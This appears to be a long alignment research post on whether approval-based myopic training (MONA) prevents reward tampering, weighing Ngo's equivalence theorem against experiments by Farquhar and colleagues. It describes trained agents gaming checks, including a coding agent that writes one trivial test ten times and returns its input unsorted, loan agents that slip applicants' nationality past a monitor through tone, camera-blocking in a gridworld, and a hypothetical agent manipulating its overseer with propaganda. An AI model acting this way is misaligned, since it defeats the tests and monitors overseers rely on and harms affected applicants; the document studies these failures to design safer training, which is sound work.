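An agent learns to set up and then tamper if its overseer predicts the measurement, but to set up and then work if the overseer predicts the worth. Ordinary training on the converted reward produces the same behaviour in each case. Whether the agent tampers depends entirely on which of these the overseer predicts, not on the length of the training horizon. Anyone who expects approval to prevent tampering therefore has to explain why overseers would judge worth better step by step than they could reward it at the end.

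MONA's answer depends on a mixture that the table leaves out. Suppose the overseer has never thought of tampering. They give "set up" a 9 because they expect honest work to follow, while an automatic check still pays 100 to an agent that tampers once it is in B. Converting this mixed signal gives

R(A, set up) = 9 − 0.9 × 100 = −81

The theorem guarantees an equivalent reward here too. It subtracts 81 for entering B, which reduces the discounted return from tampering from 90 to 9. If delivering now were worth 12, an agent trained on either version of the signal would deliver, whereas an agent trained ordinarily on the measured results would still set up the tampering. No designer would choose a penalty of 81 without knowing about the tampering, but approval from an overseer who doesn't know about it has the same effect on a myopic agent.

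This is why Ngo's theorem and the MONA experiments don't contradict each other. The experiments changed only the horizon and kept the scores fixed, whereas Ngo changes the scores along with the horizon so that the behaviour stays the same. The example also shows that MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. If delivering now earns only 5, the agent enters B for reasons unrelated to tampering, finds that tampering earns 100 in one step, and learns to tamper.

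### Why approvals must not be added up

Keep "deliver now" at 12 and leave tampering out. Judged by M alone, the agent compares 12 with 9 and delivers, which is right. But suppose a developer feeds the same approvals into ordinary reinforcement learning as if they were rewards. The return from setting up is then

9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18

and the agent sets up, which is wrong. The value of the work has entered twice, once in the overseer's forecast and again when the overseer scores the work itself. The converted rewards of 12, 0 and 10 avoid this, since they lead an ordinary agent to compare 12 with 0.9 × 10 = 9.

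The mistake is easy to make because people tend to give approval when asked for a reward. In a 2015 experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, people training an agent often signalled how good an action was compared with the best one available. An agent that treated these signals as immediate rewards had an incentive to stay in states that earned nothing.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a three-state model to examine how much damage this can do. The agent starts in a common state that gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach a halfway state, which has a reward of −1, and then a goal state, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. If each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success and the goal's reward is 1,000, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of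 999, or about 9.8 per step.

Suppose the reward function also gives 50 for being in the halfway state, because getting there is a good sign. An agent that stays there receives 50 per step, while one that keeps making the round receives about 10.3, so the agent stays. Its true result is a loss of 1 per step, the worst possible for any policy in this model. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing value into reward to any fixed degree, however slight, has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The proof covers only this model, but they expect the problem wherever an agent can repeat a promising step more easily than it can repeat the success itself.

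In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), trace such cases to the way developers fit reward functions to people's choices. For example, people might compare two short paths for a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner, where both paths stop before reaching the treasure. Neither path earns a reward, so the usual fitting method is based on the assumption that people will be indifferent between them. But people prefer the path that heads toward the treasure, so the fitted function rewards the robot for being nearer to it. Van Roy proposes learning rewards and values as two separate functions, and scoring each path by the rewards collected along it plus the value of the state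 where it ends.

Developers of language models run the same risk when they use estimated Q-values as rewards for individual reasoning steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can go badly wrong. On a scale where the total reward for a task runs from 0 to 1, they construct a case in which the resulting policy falls at least a third short of the best one. They also prove that a closely related quantity is safe to add up. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state the agent is already in. In the example the best policy is worth 12 in A and 10 in B, so the advantages are

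deliver now: 12 − 12 = 0

set up: 9 − 12 = −3

work: 10 − 10 = 0

Setting up and then working totals −3 and delivering totals 0, so the agent delivers. Subtracting the value of the current state removes any credit already given to an earlier step. The guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Bradley Knox and others in which agents did poorly when they maximised the sum of a learned approximation to the advantage.

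Another option is to keep the scores but stop adding them. *Stop Summation* proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onwards. In the example, "set up" then gets 9 (the smaller of 9 and 10), and the agent again correctly prefers 12. In tests on mathematical reasoning with three base models, summing the step scores made training collapse almost at once. With the minimum, the models performed as well as those trained on verified final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. The scores in these tests rated whether each step was correct, not its long-term value, so the collapse was not strictly double counting. It still suggests that the rule for combining scores matters as much as the scores.

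### What the theorem assumes

Ngo's theorem applies only when the training signal is fixed and the agent cannot influence it. If an agent could overwrite its own scores at certain steps, ordinary training would teach it to steer towards those steps. Myopic training would reinforce the overwriting when an opportunity came up, but not the earlier actions that led to it. Ngo recognised this exception but thought it mattered little in practice, because breaking into the training code is hard enough that an agent is unlikely to do it by accident. An agent that managed it would already have intended to, and developers need to prevent that intention.

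Influencing a measurement is different from influencing the scoring rule. In the DeepMind gridworld, for instance, an agent can block the camera that records when a box drops into a hole. The theorem still covers this kind of tampering, because a blocked camera can count as part of the state and the rule for scoring each state stays the same. As with the sales forecast, the converted reward is one that nobody would have thought to write.

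The conversion also needs a score for every action, including actions the agent never proposes, because it subtracts the best score available in the next state. If the workshop agent's next action is an email of 100 tokens, and each token can be any of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible emails. An overseer who rates three drafts has supplied only a tiny fraction of the scores in M. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each token as a separate action, since a language model already produces a score for every possible next token. Ngo expected that anyone able to calculate accurate approvals could find a nearly equivalent reward, even if they couldn't use the exact formula.

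### Cost, speed and foresight

The theorem compares the behaviour that two signals would favour once both have been produced. It does not cover the resources needed to produce the signals, how quickly an agent learns from them, or who has to understand the task.

Ngo's main objection to approval was that it is harder to provide than outcome rewards. A reward for winning at Go takes a few lines of code. Scoring each of AlphaGo's moves for its long-term value would have required someone who understood the moves, and he estimated that this would have set the program back by years or decades. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then, whereas an approving overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was good. If both signals reinforce the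 same behaviour, Ngo saw no reason to use the harder one.

Shah replied that somebody has to predict consequences either way, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. He would rather have the overseer make the predictions, with help from the agent, than trust the agent to choose actions by its own standard of what is good.

The agent learns faster from approval. Credit assignment, which means dividing the credit for a result among the steps that led to it, is one of the hard parts of reinforcement learning. An overseer who gives "set up" a 9 has already assigned the credit. The agent needs to see that score only once to learn that setting up is better than an action scored 5. After the conversion, the agent sees a 0 for setting up, so it has to go on to B, earn the 10 and pass that value back to A before it learns the same thing. With twenty preparatory steps, it has to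 pass the value back twenty times.

Shah therefore asked why anyone who had good approvals would convert them. Approval is a fixed target that an agent can learn by ordinary supervised learning, whereas the target in Q-learning changes with the agent's own estimates. Ngo accepted that the conversion alone makes training worse, but thought outcome-based training helps when overseers go back and correct judgements that turned out to be wrong. This raises the separate problem of what happens to approval when developers retrain it on results.

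Jia and colleagues put a limit on how much step-by-step feedback can save. They ask how well a learner can do if its records show only the total reward of each attempt, compared with records that show the reward for every step. The learner can estimate the missing step rewards by finding values that add up to the recorded totals. The error this introduces is at most proportional to

H^1.5 / √n

where H is the number of steps in the task and n the number of recorded attempts, provided that the records cover the situations the new policy will meet. Earlier analyses had allowed for a cost that grew exponentially with the length of the task. Under this bound, a task ten times as long needs at most about a thousand times as many attempts for the same accuracy. A developer with millions of short mathematics problems might accept that, but for projects that each take a month it would be prohibitive.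 The comparison also concerns rewards for single steps, which contain no foresight, so it captures only part of what Shah's overseer supplies.

The two sides disagree most about whether it matters who makes the forecast. In the theorem, M is a set of numbers, and it makes no difference whether they came from a careful engineer or a million trial runs. For Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, the origin of the numbers is essential. An overseer who scores a step by imagining how they would finish the job themselves can be accurate about the measurement and still never encourage tampering. They would do the honest work in B, so their correct forecast for setting up is 9, although the highest possible result is 90. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on forecasts of this kind does at least as well as the overseer would have done. It need not reach the best possible score,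 which is an advantage when the measurement is faulty.

Ngo doubted that the advantage would last in an agent good enough to compete with ones trained on outcomes. He imagined an agent that writes a best-selling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it, and gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Ngo argued that a prediction too vague to have this effect is also too vague to guide demanding work such as building a rocket, where the overseer has to see months ahead why a particular bolt will be needed.

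The argument assumes that useful plans require at least as much detailed foresight as manipulative ones. This is plausible for building rockets, since one wrong bolt can ruin a rocket, while propaganda can still work after much rewording. It is less convincing for work like the workshop agent's, because the overseer knows that hotels fill up and can approve a deposit without predicting what the agent will write later.

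### What an equivalent reward reveals

Alex Turner thought that Ngo's argument also applied to agents that nobody would expect to seek power. Suppose every action has a random number between 0 and 1, and an agent always takes the action with the highest number. The conversion produces a reward for which this agent is optimal. The best policies for the rewards that people write down do tend to acquire money and influence, but every policy is optimal for some reward, and most policies don't acquire either.

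The result for language models strengthens his point. If every model's token scores are the optimal Q-function for some reward, then so are those of a model with random weights. Rafailov and colleagues note that the corresponding reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore does not show whether an agent is dangerous, which depends on how the overseer arrives at the scores.

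Ngo answered that a useful overseer's scores are far from random. To train a capable agent, the overseer has to rate actions by how much they help bring about valuable states, and gaining resources usually helps. The overseer could mark down unauthorised gains, but a reward designer who was equally able to notice them could penalise them too. Turner suspected that this last claim was their real disagreement. Shah also disputed it. He thought that people are better at giving approval than at specifying rewards, and that small errors in approval are less likely than small errors in rewards to encourage a catastrophe. A theorem about exact signals does not cover this argument, because it concerns mistakes.

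Turner also raised a more technical objection. Suppose the agent can deliver its forecast through the client's normal login or by bypassing it, and the client ends up with the same file either way. The overseer gives the first action a 5 and the second a 1. A reward that depends only on the resulting state must be the same for both, so it cannot reproduce these approvals. Ngo's formula can, because its reward depends on the action as well as on where it leads. But this makes approval equivalent to rewarding conduct and results together, which is a weaker conclusion than the claim that approval amounts to rewarding outcomes.

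How much this objection matters depends on what the state includes. If a log records how the agent got in, the two actions lead to different states, and a reward based on states can differ between them. For the language models that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the state is the whole text so far, so different actions always lead to different states and the objection no longer applies. It still applies where evaluators look only at the finished product.

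Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed to a kind of myopic training that doesn't score consequences. In the imitation-based version of iterated amplification, the model's score depends only on how closely it matches what the overseer would do. Suppose that in the forecasting example, matching the overseer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The overseer would set up and then work, so those two actions earn 1, while delivering now and tampering earn 0. However persuasive the results of tampering might be, it scores badly because the overseer wouldn't have done it.

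The conversion still works, giving a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 for setting up. But that small number contains no information about sales forecasts or data. Hubinger's case is consistent with the theorem but undermines the inference from it, because an overseer who never evaluates the model's plan can't be persuaded by the plan's effects. Shah asked how much this differs from rewarding outcomes, since the overseer presumably chooses their own actions for their long-term results. Others in the discussion added that a model trained to copy an outcome-driven learner has much the same incentives as the learner. Hubinger answered that a faithful copy would reproduce the original's quirks, while a system pursuing the reward directly would not.

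Ngo granted that imitation escapes his argument about manipulated overseers. He doubted that it could keep up with other ways of training capable agents.

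## Are mistakes in approval less dangerous than mistakes in outcome rewards?

Shah defended approval by comparing the effects of mistakes that Ngo's theorem leaves out. He claimed that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophe the agent's best option, while a small error in approval is unlikely to do so. Like MONA's theorem, his claim covers only what training encourages.

Shah's main reason was that most simple rewards favour gaining resources and control, while approval favours this only if the overseer rates it highly. He also cited the many known cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward.

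### The boat and the berry collector

In one of those cases, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the reward. The boat learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Shah argued that approval would have prevented this, because a person watching would not have approved of the turns that took the boat in a circle, even if they had not foreseen this behavior.

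However, the example replaces not only rewards with approval, but also an automatic points counter with a person. A person handing out rewards would probably have stopped the boat too. Shah largely accepted this, but thought people are better at giving approval than rewards. He cited COACH, a method for learning from human feedback that James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017. Farquhar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people's feedback often reflects foresight.

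Ngo thought this advantage was limited to tasks where the trainer already knows what the agent should do and only has to push it in that direction. He repeated his objection that rewards are much easier to give to an agent that is supposed to invent strategies.

Ngo's own example was an agent that can pick 10 berries from its own bushes, or spend a step seizing a neighbour's field and then pick 50. With a reward of one point per berry and a discount factor of 0.9, seizing the field is worth 45, so the agent does it. Ngo asked Shah to compare this with an equally simple form of approval, in which the overseer rates each action by the number of berries they expect it to lead to. If the overseer forecasts correctly, they also rate the seizure at 45, and the agent again learns to seize the field. Ngo accepted that most approval functions are harmless, but saw no merit in that if none of the harmless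 ones produces the behaviour people want.

Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo repeated that a person giving rewards could notice and penalise the same behaviour. He granted that approval forces overseers to watch, but doubted that anyone would go to the effort of forecasting the results of every action just to keep overseers attentive.

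By this point Ngo and Shah agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes. Shah thought that they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and forecast consequences only when something is new to them. For example, most people reject killing one person so that doctors can use the organs to save five, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by working out the results. An overseer who follows such rules gives the seizure a low score because it is theft, however many berries they expect from it, while an overseer who thinks only about berries could approve it.

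Shah said his claim assumed an overseer more capable than the agent, as in iterated amplification. He conceded that if the agent is more capable, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences, and approval might be no better than ordinary reinforcement learning at producing the right behaviour. Ngo said that he had also mainly been considering more capable overseers, and that the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification.

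### What counts as a small error

Shah did not define "small", and the most obvious definition doesn't support him. Suppose every approval score differs from the true long-term value by at most ε. The agent may then choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2ε, because one score can be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. If this happens at every step, the total loss is at most

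2ε + γ·2ε + γ²·2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

Now suppose instead that every reward is wrong by at most ε. The return of any plan is then wrong by at most ε / (1 − γ), so the plan that looks best can fall short of the true best by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). This is the same limit as for approval, and it equals 2 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. If overseers' errors are proportional to the size of the number they estimate, approval has the worse guarantee, because overseers have to estimate whole returns, which at this discount rate can be ten times as large as a single reward.

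Shah's claim must therefore concern errors that are small in another sense, such as a forgotten consideration that leaves most scores right but a few badly wrong. A reward that counts berries and omits the neighbours is accurate on every ordinary day in the garden. An agent that maximises its return will seek out the rare situations where the omission increases that return, even if they are many steps away. An agent trained on approval has no such reason to look for them, although the overseer may still make the same omission when judging a proposed seizure.

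Ngo objected to measuring an error by the number of situations it affects, because that number depends on how the task is described. He thought the mistakes that matter are those in the process that produces the scores, where a single mistake can make many scores wrong.

Alex Turner sided with Shah. He imagined one agent that maximises an imperfect measure of whether he has a fun day, and another that chooses actions according to whether he thinks they will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world. The second would do so only if many more or less independent judgements went wrong in ways that fit together into a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because Turner bases them all on the same forecast of what will lead to a fun adventure.

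These positions can imply very different risks. Suppose a dangerous plan needs approval for five bad steps, and the overseer wrongly approves one bad step in ten. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer approves the whole plan with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the same false belief causes all five mistakes, the probability is one in ten. Even a 1% chance of a shared false belief, with independent mistakes the rest of the time, raises the probability to about one in 100, a thousand times higher than if the mistakes were always independent.

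Ngo's picture fits most real overseers better. Someone who wrongly trusts a hotel chain will approve the workshop agent's enquiry, the deposit and the contract for the same reason, and a model used as an overseer has the same blind spots at every step. But correlated mistakes don't necessarily lead an agent to seek power, and Turner asked why they would. An agent can mislead its overseer without seeking any wider influence. Another participant suggested that a search through every possible action for the highest approval might well find something like a takeover, whereas a realistic agent would manipulate only Turner and his immediate surroundings.

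Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested that a useful notion of myopic training should pick out methods in which small errors in the score are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Scoring one step at a time isn't enough for this, because the score may come from a far-sighted system that has already carried an error through its whole plan.

Demski's example was HCH, an idealised version of iterated amplification in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. If each answer contains its own random error, the errors do little harm. But if one copy reaches a wrong conclusion about human values and many others rely on it, the result can be as bad as with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the workshop agent, a wrong price for one hotel would be the first kind of error, and a mistaken belief that participants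 care only about cost would be the second. Demski didn't know how to define the distinction.

He also described a case where approval has a clear advantage. A berry-collecting agent trained one step at a time gets no approval for building something that will later help it fool its judge. If developers instead train the agent to maximise its total future approval, building such a thing may be worthwhile.

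### Overseers who are swayed by their own forecasts

In Ngo's example of the novel, the overseer's forecast can still expose them to manipulation. If they predict the whole book to score its opening, they also take in its propaganda. They could instead predict only that the book will contain propaganda, but they also have to judge whether it will sell. The propaganda may help make it a bestseller, so Ngo thought they would still have to analyse it closely. They can't just mark it down, because he assumes that they don't know what would manipulate them. If they did know, they could withhold an ordinary reward just as easily, and approval would have no advantage.

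A vaguer forecast would not sway the overseer, but Ngo thought it would also be too vague to train a competitive agent. His argument fails if manipulation requires more precise forecasts than useful work does. He thought engineering usually required more precision than manipulation, which he illustrated with the example of the rocket and its bolts.

The rocket example supports Ngo's premise less well than it seems to. The agent can first submit a drawing of the engine, with the load on each joint, for approval. When it later orders a bolt, the overseer compares the order with the drawing and doesn't have to predict anything the agent will do. The drawing still contains the useful detail, but the overseer and other engineers can inspect it. Much demanding work produces plans, specifications and prototypes of this kind. Ngo's premise is more plausible when success depends on exact wording,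 as in a delicate negotiation, because the sentences that would make the plan succeed could also sway the overseer.

His assumption about what overseers can recognise is also stricter than necessary. An overseer might miss propaganda spread through 300 pages but object at once to a one-line forecast that a lovable robot will make readers trust AI companies, so a rough forecast would protect that overseer better than a detailed one.

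Farquhar and colleagues provide some evidence on how errors in forecasts affect an agent trained on approval. In their gridworld, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can collect extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second. They calculated how good each situation was for a policy that behaved as intended, added random noise, and used the result as approval. The noisier the approval, the less consistently the myopic agent did its job. When they let the agent optimise over several steps, it could perform well without hacking even under heavy noise, but over longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

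In another experiment, an agent given no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent given very noisy approval. Bad approval can therefore be worse than none, at least when the agent also plans several steps ahead.

Rough forecasts were good enough in this setting, which counts somewhat against Ngo's premise. But the test covers only the half of his comparison about usefulness, since the agent had no way to persuade an overseer using a board of boxes. The noise was also random, which by Demski's standard is the less dangerous kind of error. A longer horizon also doesn't always change behaviour in a predictable direction. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

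### The same scores with and without later credit

The two language-model experiments in the MONA paper test Demski's clear case, in which developers use the same imperfect scores in two ways. Each task has two steps, and only ordinary training credits the first step for the reward at the second.

In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes a program. A fixed copy of the same model scores each test for whether it is valid and correct, but ignores coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests check. The program earns a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured true performance with separate, higher-quality tests that they did not use in training. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room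 for improvement.

They trained ten agents with each method. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds made fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary agents were already writing narrower tests. One task was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, whereas the MONA agent included whole sentences and a string of spaces.

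By about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were hacking openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, one wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the length penalty made the hack more attractive. At 0.002 per character, leaving out the call to Python's sorting function reduces the penalty by 0.016. Shah claimed in 2020 that reward details this small can change an agent's incentives.

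In the loan task, where the agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from its own summary, a monitor penalises any reference to nationality. To create the correct answers, the researchers first accepted applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejected the rest. They then reversed a random 30% of the decisions and assigned each applicant's nationality to match the final decision. Cash flow therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality is

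0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Across five training runs per method, the ordinary agents scored well above this limit and the MONA agents reached roughly 0.4. The monitor penalized both kinds very little, by less than 0.002 on a scale of 1. To find out whether the ordinary agents were using nationality anyway, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary agents' rewards fell sharply, while the MONA agents' hardly changed. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality indirectly in their summaries.

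| | Coding task | Loan task |
|---|---|---|
| What the first-step score misses | Tests that cover too little of the problem | Indirect signs of nationality |
| Reward in training, ordinary agent | Higher | Well above 0.4 |
| Reward in training, MONA agent | Lower | About 0.4 |
| True performance, ordinary agent | Poor on separate tests | Decisions depend on nationality |
| True performance, MONA agent | Better on separate tests | Decisions don't depend on nationality |

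Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the loan hack needed two steps. They gave each agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries alone were influencing whichever model read them. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

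In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment, and that this reluctance shaped what it went on to try. Even a reversed score therefore made little difference, and the gap between the two methods came from whether the summary got credit for the decision.

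Ngo had argued that an overseer could catch the same bad behaviour under either kind of training. These results answer part of that argument. In both tasks, the first-step score did not detect the hack at all under either method, yet only the ordinary agents learned it, so the protection didn't depend on anyone noticing the hack.

### What the comparison leaves open

The experiments don't test a third condition, the reward that Ngo's theorem describes. Suppose repetitive and varied tests both earn 0.10 at the first step, and the best program earns 0.93 after repetitive tests but 0.91 after varied ones, because varied tests require a slightly longer program. With no discounting, the three ways of training compare as follows.

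| | Repetitive tests | Varied tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, total reward | 0.10 + 0.93 = 1.03 | 0.10 + 0.91 = 1.01 |
| MONA, first-step score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Converted reward for the first step | 0.10 − 0.93 = −0.83 | 0.10 − 0.91 = −0.81 |
| Ordinary training on the converted reward, total | −0.83 + 0.93 = 0.10 | −0.81 + 0.91 = 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours the repetitive tests by 0.02. With the converted reward, it favours neither option, like MONA. A third group of agents, given ordinary training on the converted reward, should therefore have behaved well, which would have been consistent with both Ngo and Shah. But as with the sales forecast, developers could calculate the converted reward only if they already knew about the hack, in this case which tests are easy to satisfy.

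The experiments also provide little evidence about Shah's claim that people make safer mistakes when they approve than when they reward. Testing it would require one group of people to rate steps and another to reward results on the same task, and then training an agent on each set of judgements. In these experiments, the scores came from a language model and automatic checks, and both methods used all of these scores.

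Neither task needed much foresight from the overseer, either. A valid test or a neutral summary is useful whatever the agent does next. The experiments therefore did not test Ngo's concern about plans like the rocket, where a step has no value unless the overseer can see what it is for.

Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected ordinary training to go wrong, but it sometimes didn't. In early versions of the coding task, the starting model was so unlikely to hack that both methods produced well-behaved agents. They also built a third task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up and call the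 result inconclusive. The two successful experiments therefore show what can happen when a hack is easy for the starting model to find, but not how often it will be.

An agent might also avoid a hack only because it never encountered the hack. In the coding task, both MONA and ordinary agents tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary agents learned it. In the gridworld, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

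Later work has revisited parts of these experiments on a small scale. Andy Arditi and colleagues used a variant of the loan task and found that models rewarded for using nationality conveyed it indirectly even without a monitor. This supports the result for ordinary training but doesn't test MONA. Heath re-analysed gridworld data that DeepMind had released. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the original findings but don't come from new runs.

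Heath's own runs bear more directly on mistaken approval, because they replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that learned from examples what to approve. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to hack. Heath also built overseers with random and systematic errors, and proposes testing correlated and adversarial errors next, with much longer training.

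## What happens when approval is computed from outcomes?

In the two language-model experiments, nobody calculated the score for the first step from what happened at the second. Developers have good reasons to want scores based on outcomes. Results are often easier to collect than forecasts, and an overseer who has read the reply to an email can judge the email better than one who has to guess the reply. MONA still excludes such scores, and Farquhar and colleagues also rule out step scores that developers reverse-engineer from results. In practice, scores can depend on results to varying degrees, and some scores that are called process supervision depend on little else.

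### Six ways to construct the score

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They differ mainly in who finishes the task after the proposed step, and whether they do so in their head, in a simulator or in the world.

Suppose the soft and thorough versions of the workshop agent's feedback form look equally good to the overseer, who gives each a 6. If the agent finishes the job, the soft form leads to a final mark of 9 (with the cheap hall and the expensive coffee) and the thorough form to a 7. If the overseer finishes the job and books a decent hall, the soft form still leads to an 8, because its questions cover only things that participants tend to like.

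| How the overseer arrives at the score | What enters it | Soft form / thorough form | Hacks that training can reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task themselves | The step and the overseer's own plan | 6 / 6 | Steps that mislead the overseer on the spot |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The step and a general idea of the agent's abilities | 6 / 6 | The same, with more room for error about what comes next |
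| Asks a better forecaster | Whatever the forecaster knows, including the agent's tricks | 9 / 7 | Hacks that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | A measured result | 8 / 7 | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Has the agent finish in a simulator | The measured result of the agent's later steps | 9 / 7 | Any multi-step hack that works in the simulator |
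| Has the agent finish in reality | The actual result | 9 / 7 | Every multi-step hack |

An overseer who judges a step by imagining how they would finish the task themselves must be capable of carrying out the entire plan, which is very restrictive. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting the step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they classify the scores in their main language-model experiments as predictions of this kind. Using a better forecaster introduces the problem with prediction markets.

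A more basic change comes when the overseer finishes the task instead of forecasting how it will go. The overseer never intends to cheat. They take over with the soft form, book a decent hall and get an 8, compared with a 7 for the thorough form. Later the agent proposes the cheap hall. The overseer takes over again, spends the leftover budget on coffee because the form has a question about coffee, and gets a 9. Training has now reinforced both halves of the hack, although neither step received any credit for a later score.

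Having the agent finish its task in a perfect simulator creates the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Actual simulators leave things out, which gives some protection. If the simulated participants don't care about coffee, for example, the agent can't learn to win their goodwill with it. But developers could get the same protection by running ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

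The last construction simply is ordinary reinforcement learning, as the update rule shows. Many training algorithms change a model by adding up, over all steps,

(score of the step) × (nudge that makes the action taken at that step more likely)

Ordinary training scores step *i* by the return from that step on, rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …. MONA scores it by the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer watches the real trajectory and sets the approval to γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, the two methods give the same scores and therefore the same updates. Myopic optimization is meant to keep later rewards out of the score, so it offers no protection when the approval includes them.

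### A loan summary scored by a frozen reader

When approval is computed from outcomes, an agent can learn to influence later steps of a task in unwanted ways, even if something other than the agent carries them out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task, in which the agent summarises an application without the nationality and then decides from its summary. For some agents, a language model rated the summary. For others, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen model, which training never changed, and used the outcome of its loan decision as approval. Training was myopic in both cases. The agents trained on these outcomes quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the loan decisions changed too.

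Two summaries from an ordinarily trained agent show how slight such a signal can be. In the rigged data, every Welsh applicant should get the loan and every English applicant should be refused. Both summaries describe the same applicant, a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the researchers described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When they described her as English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful consideration.

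The frozen model couldn't learn a private code, but it didn't need one, because a language model already tends to decide more favourably after reading a favourable summary. Suppose it follows the applicant's cash flow whenever the summary is neutral. It is then right 70% of the time and earns 0.4 on average. Suppose a slanted summary changes its decision in a share *q* of the remaining 30% of cases. The average reward becomes

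0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × [q − (1 − q)] = 0.4 + 0.6q

If the slant works half the time, the summary scores 0.7 instead of 0.4. The slant doesn't lower the score in the other cases, because nationality and cash flow support the same decision there.

The frozen model was probably a worse reader than this calculation assumes. In a related test, a frozen model that read the neutral summaries of MONA agents earned only about half of what the agents earned from the same summaries. A score based on the frozen model's decisions therefore also rewards honest improvements, such as stating plainly whether income exceeds expenses. But slant can raise the score above 0.4, which is the limit for honest improvements.

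The result is consistent with MONA's theorem, which assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events. That assumption fails here because the agent's summary affects the frozen model's decision, which in turn affects the approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control that decision. The hack now requires one step by the agent instead of two, because the scoring procedure carries out the other.

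A member of the MONA team had earlier proposed a similar method, called incremental steering, to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. A strong model contributes a step, a weaker frozen model finishes the task, and the strong model receives the weaker model's reward. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, that team member still saw an advantage in tying the score more closely to real results, but conceded that the method needs more samples and that the strong model might manipulate the weak one into a multi-step hack.

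The loan experiment covers only one task, in which tone could sway the reader. If the reader were instead a program that only subtracted expenses from income, *q* would be zero and the agent would gain nothing by slanting the summary. The safety of this construction depends largely on whether the agent can influence whoever finishes the task.

### Step scores from sampled completions

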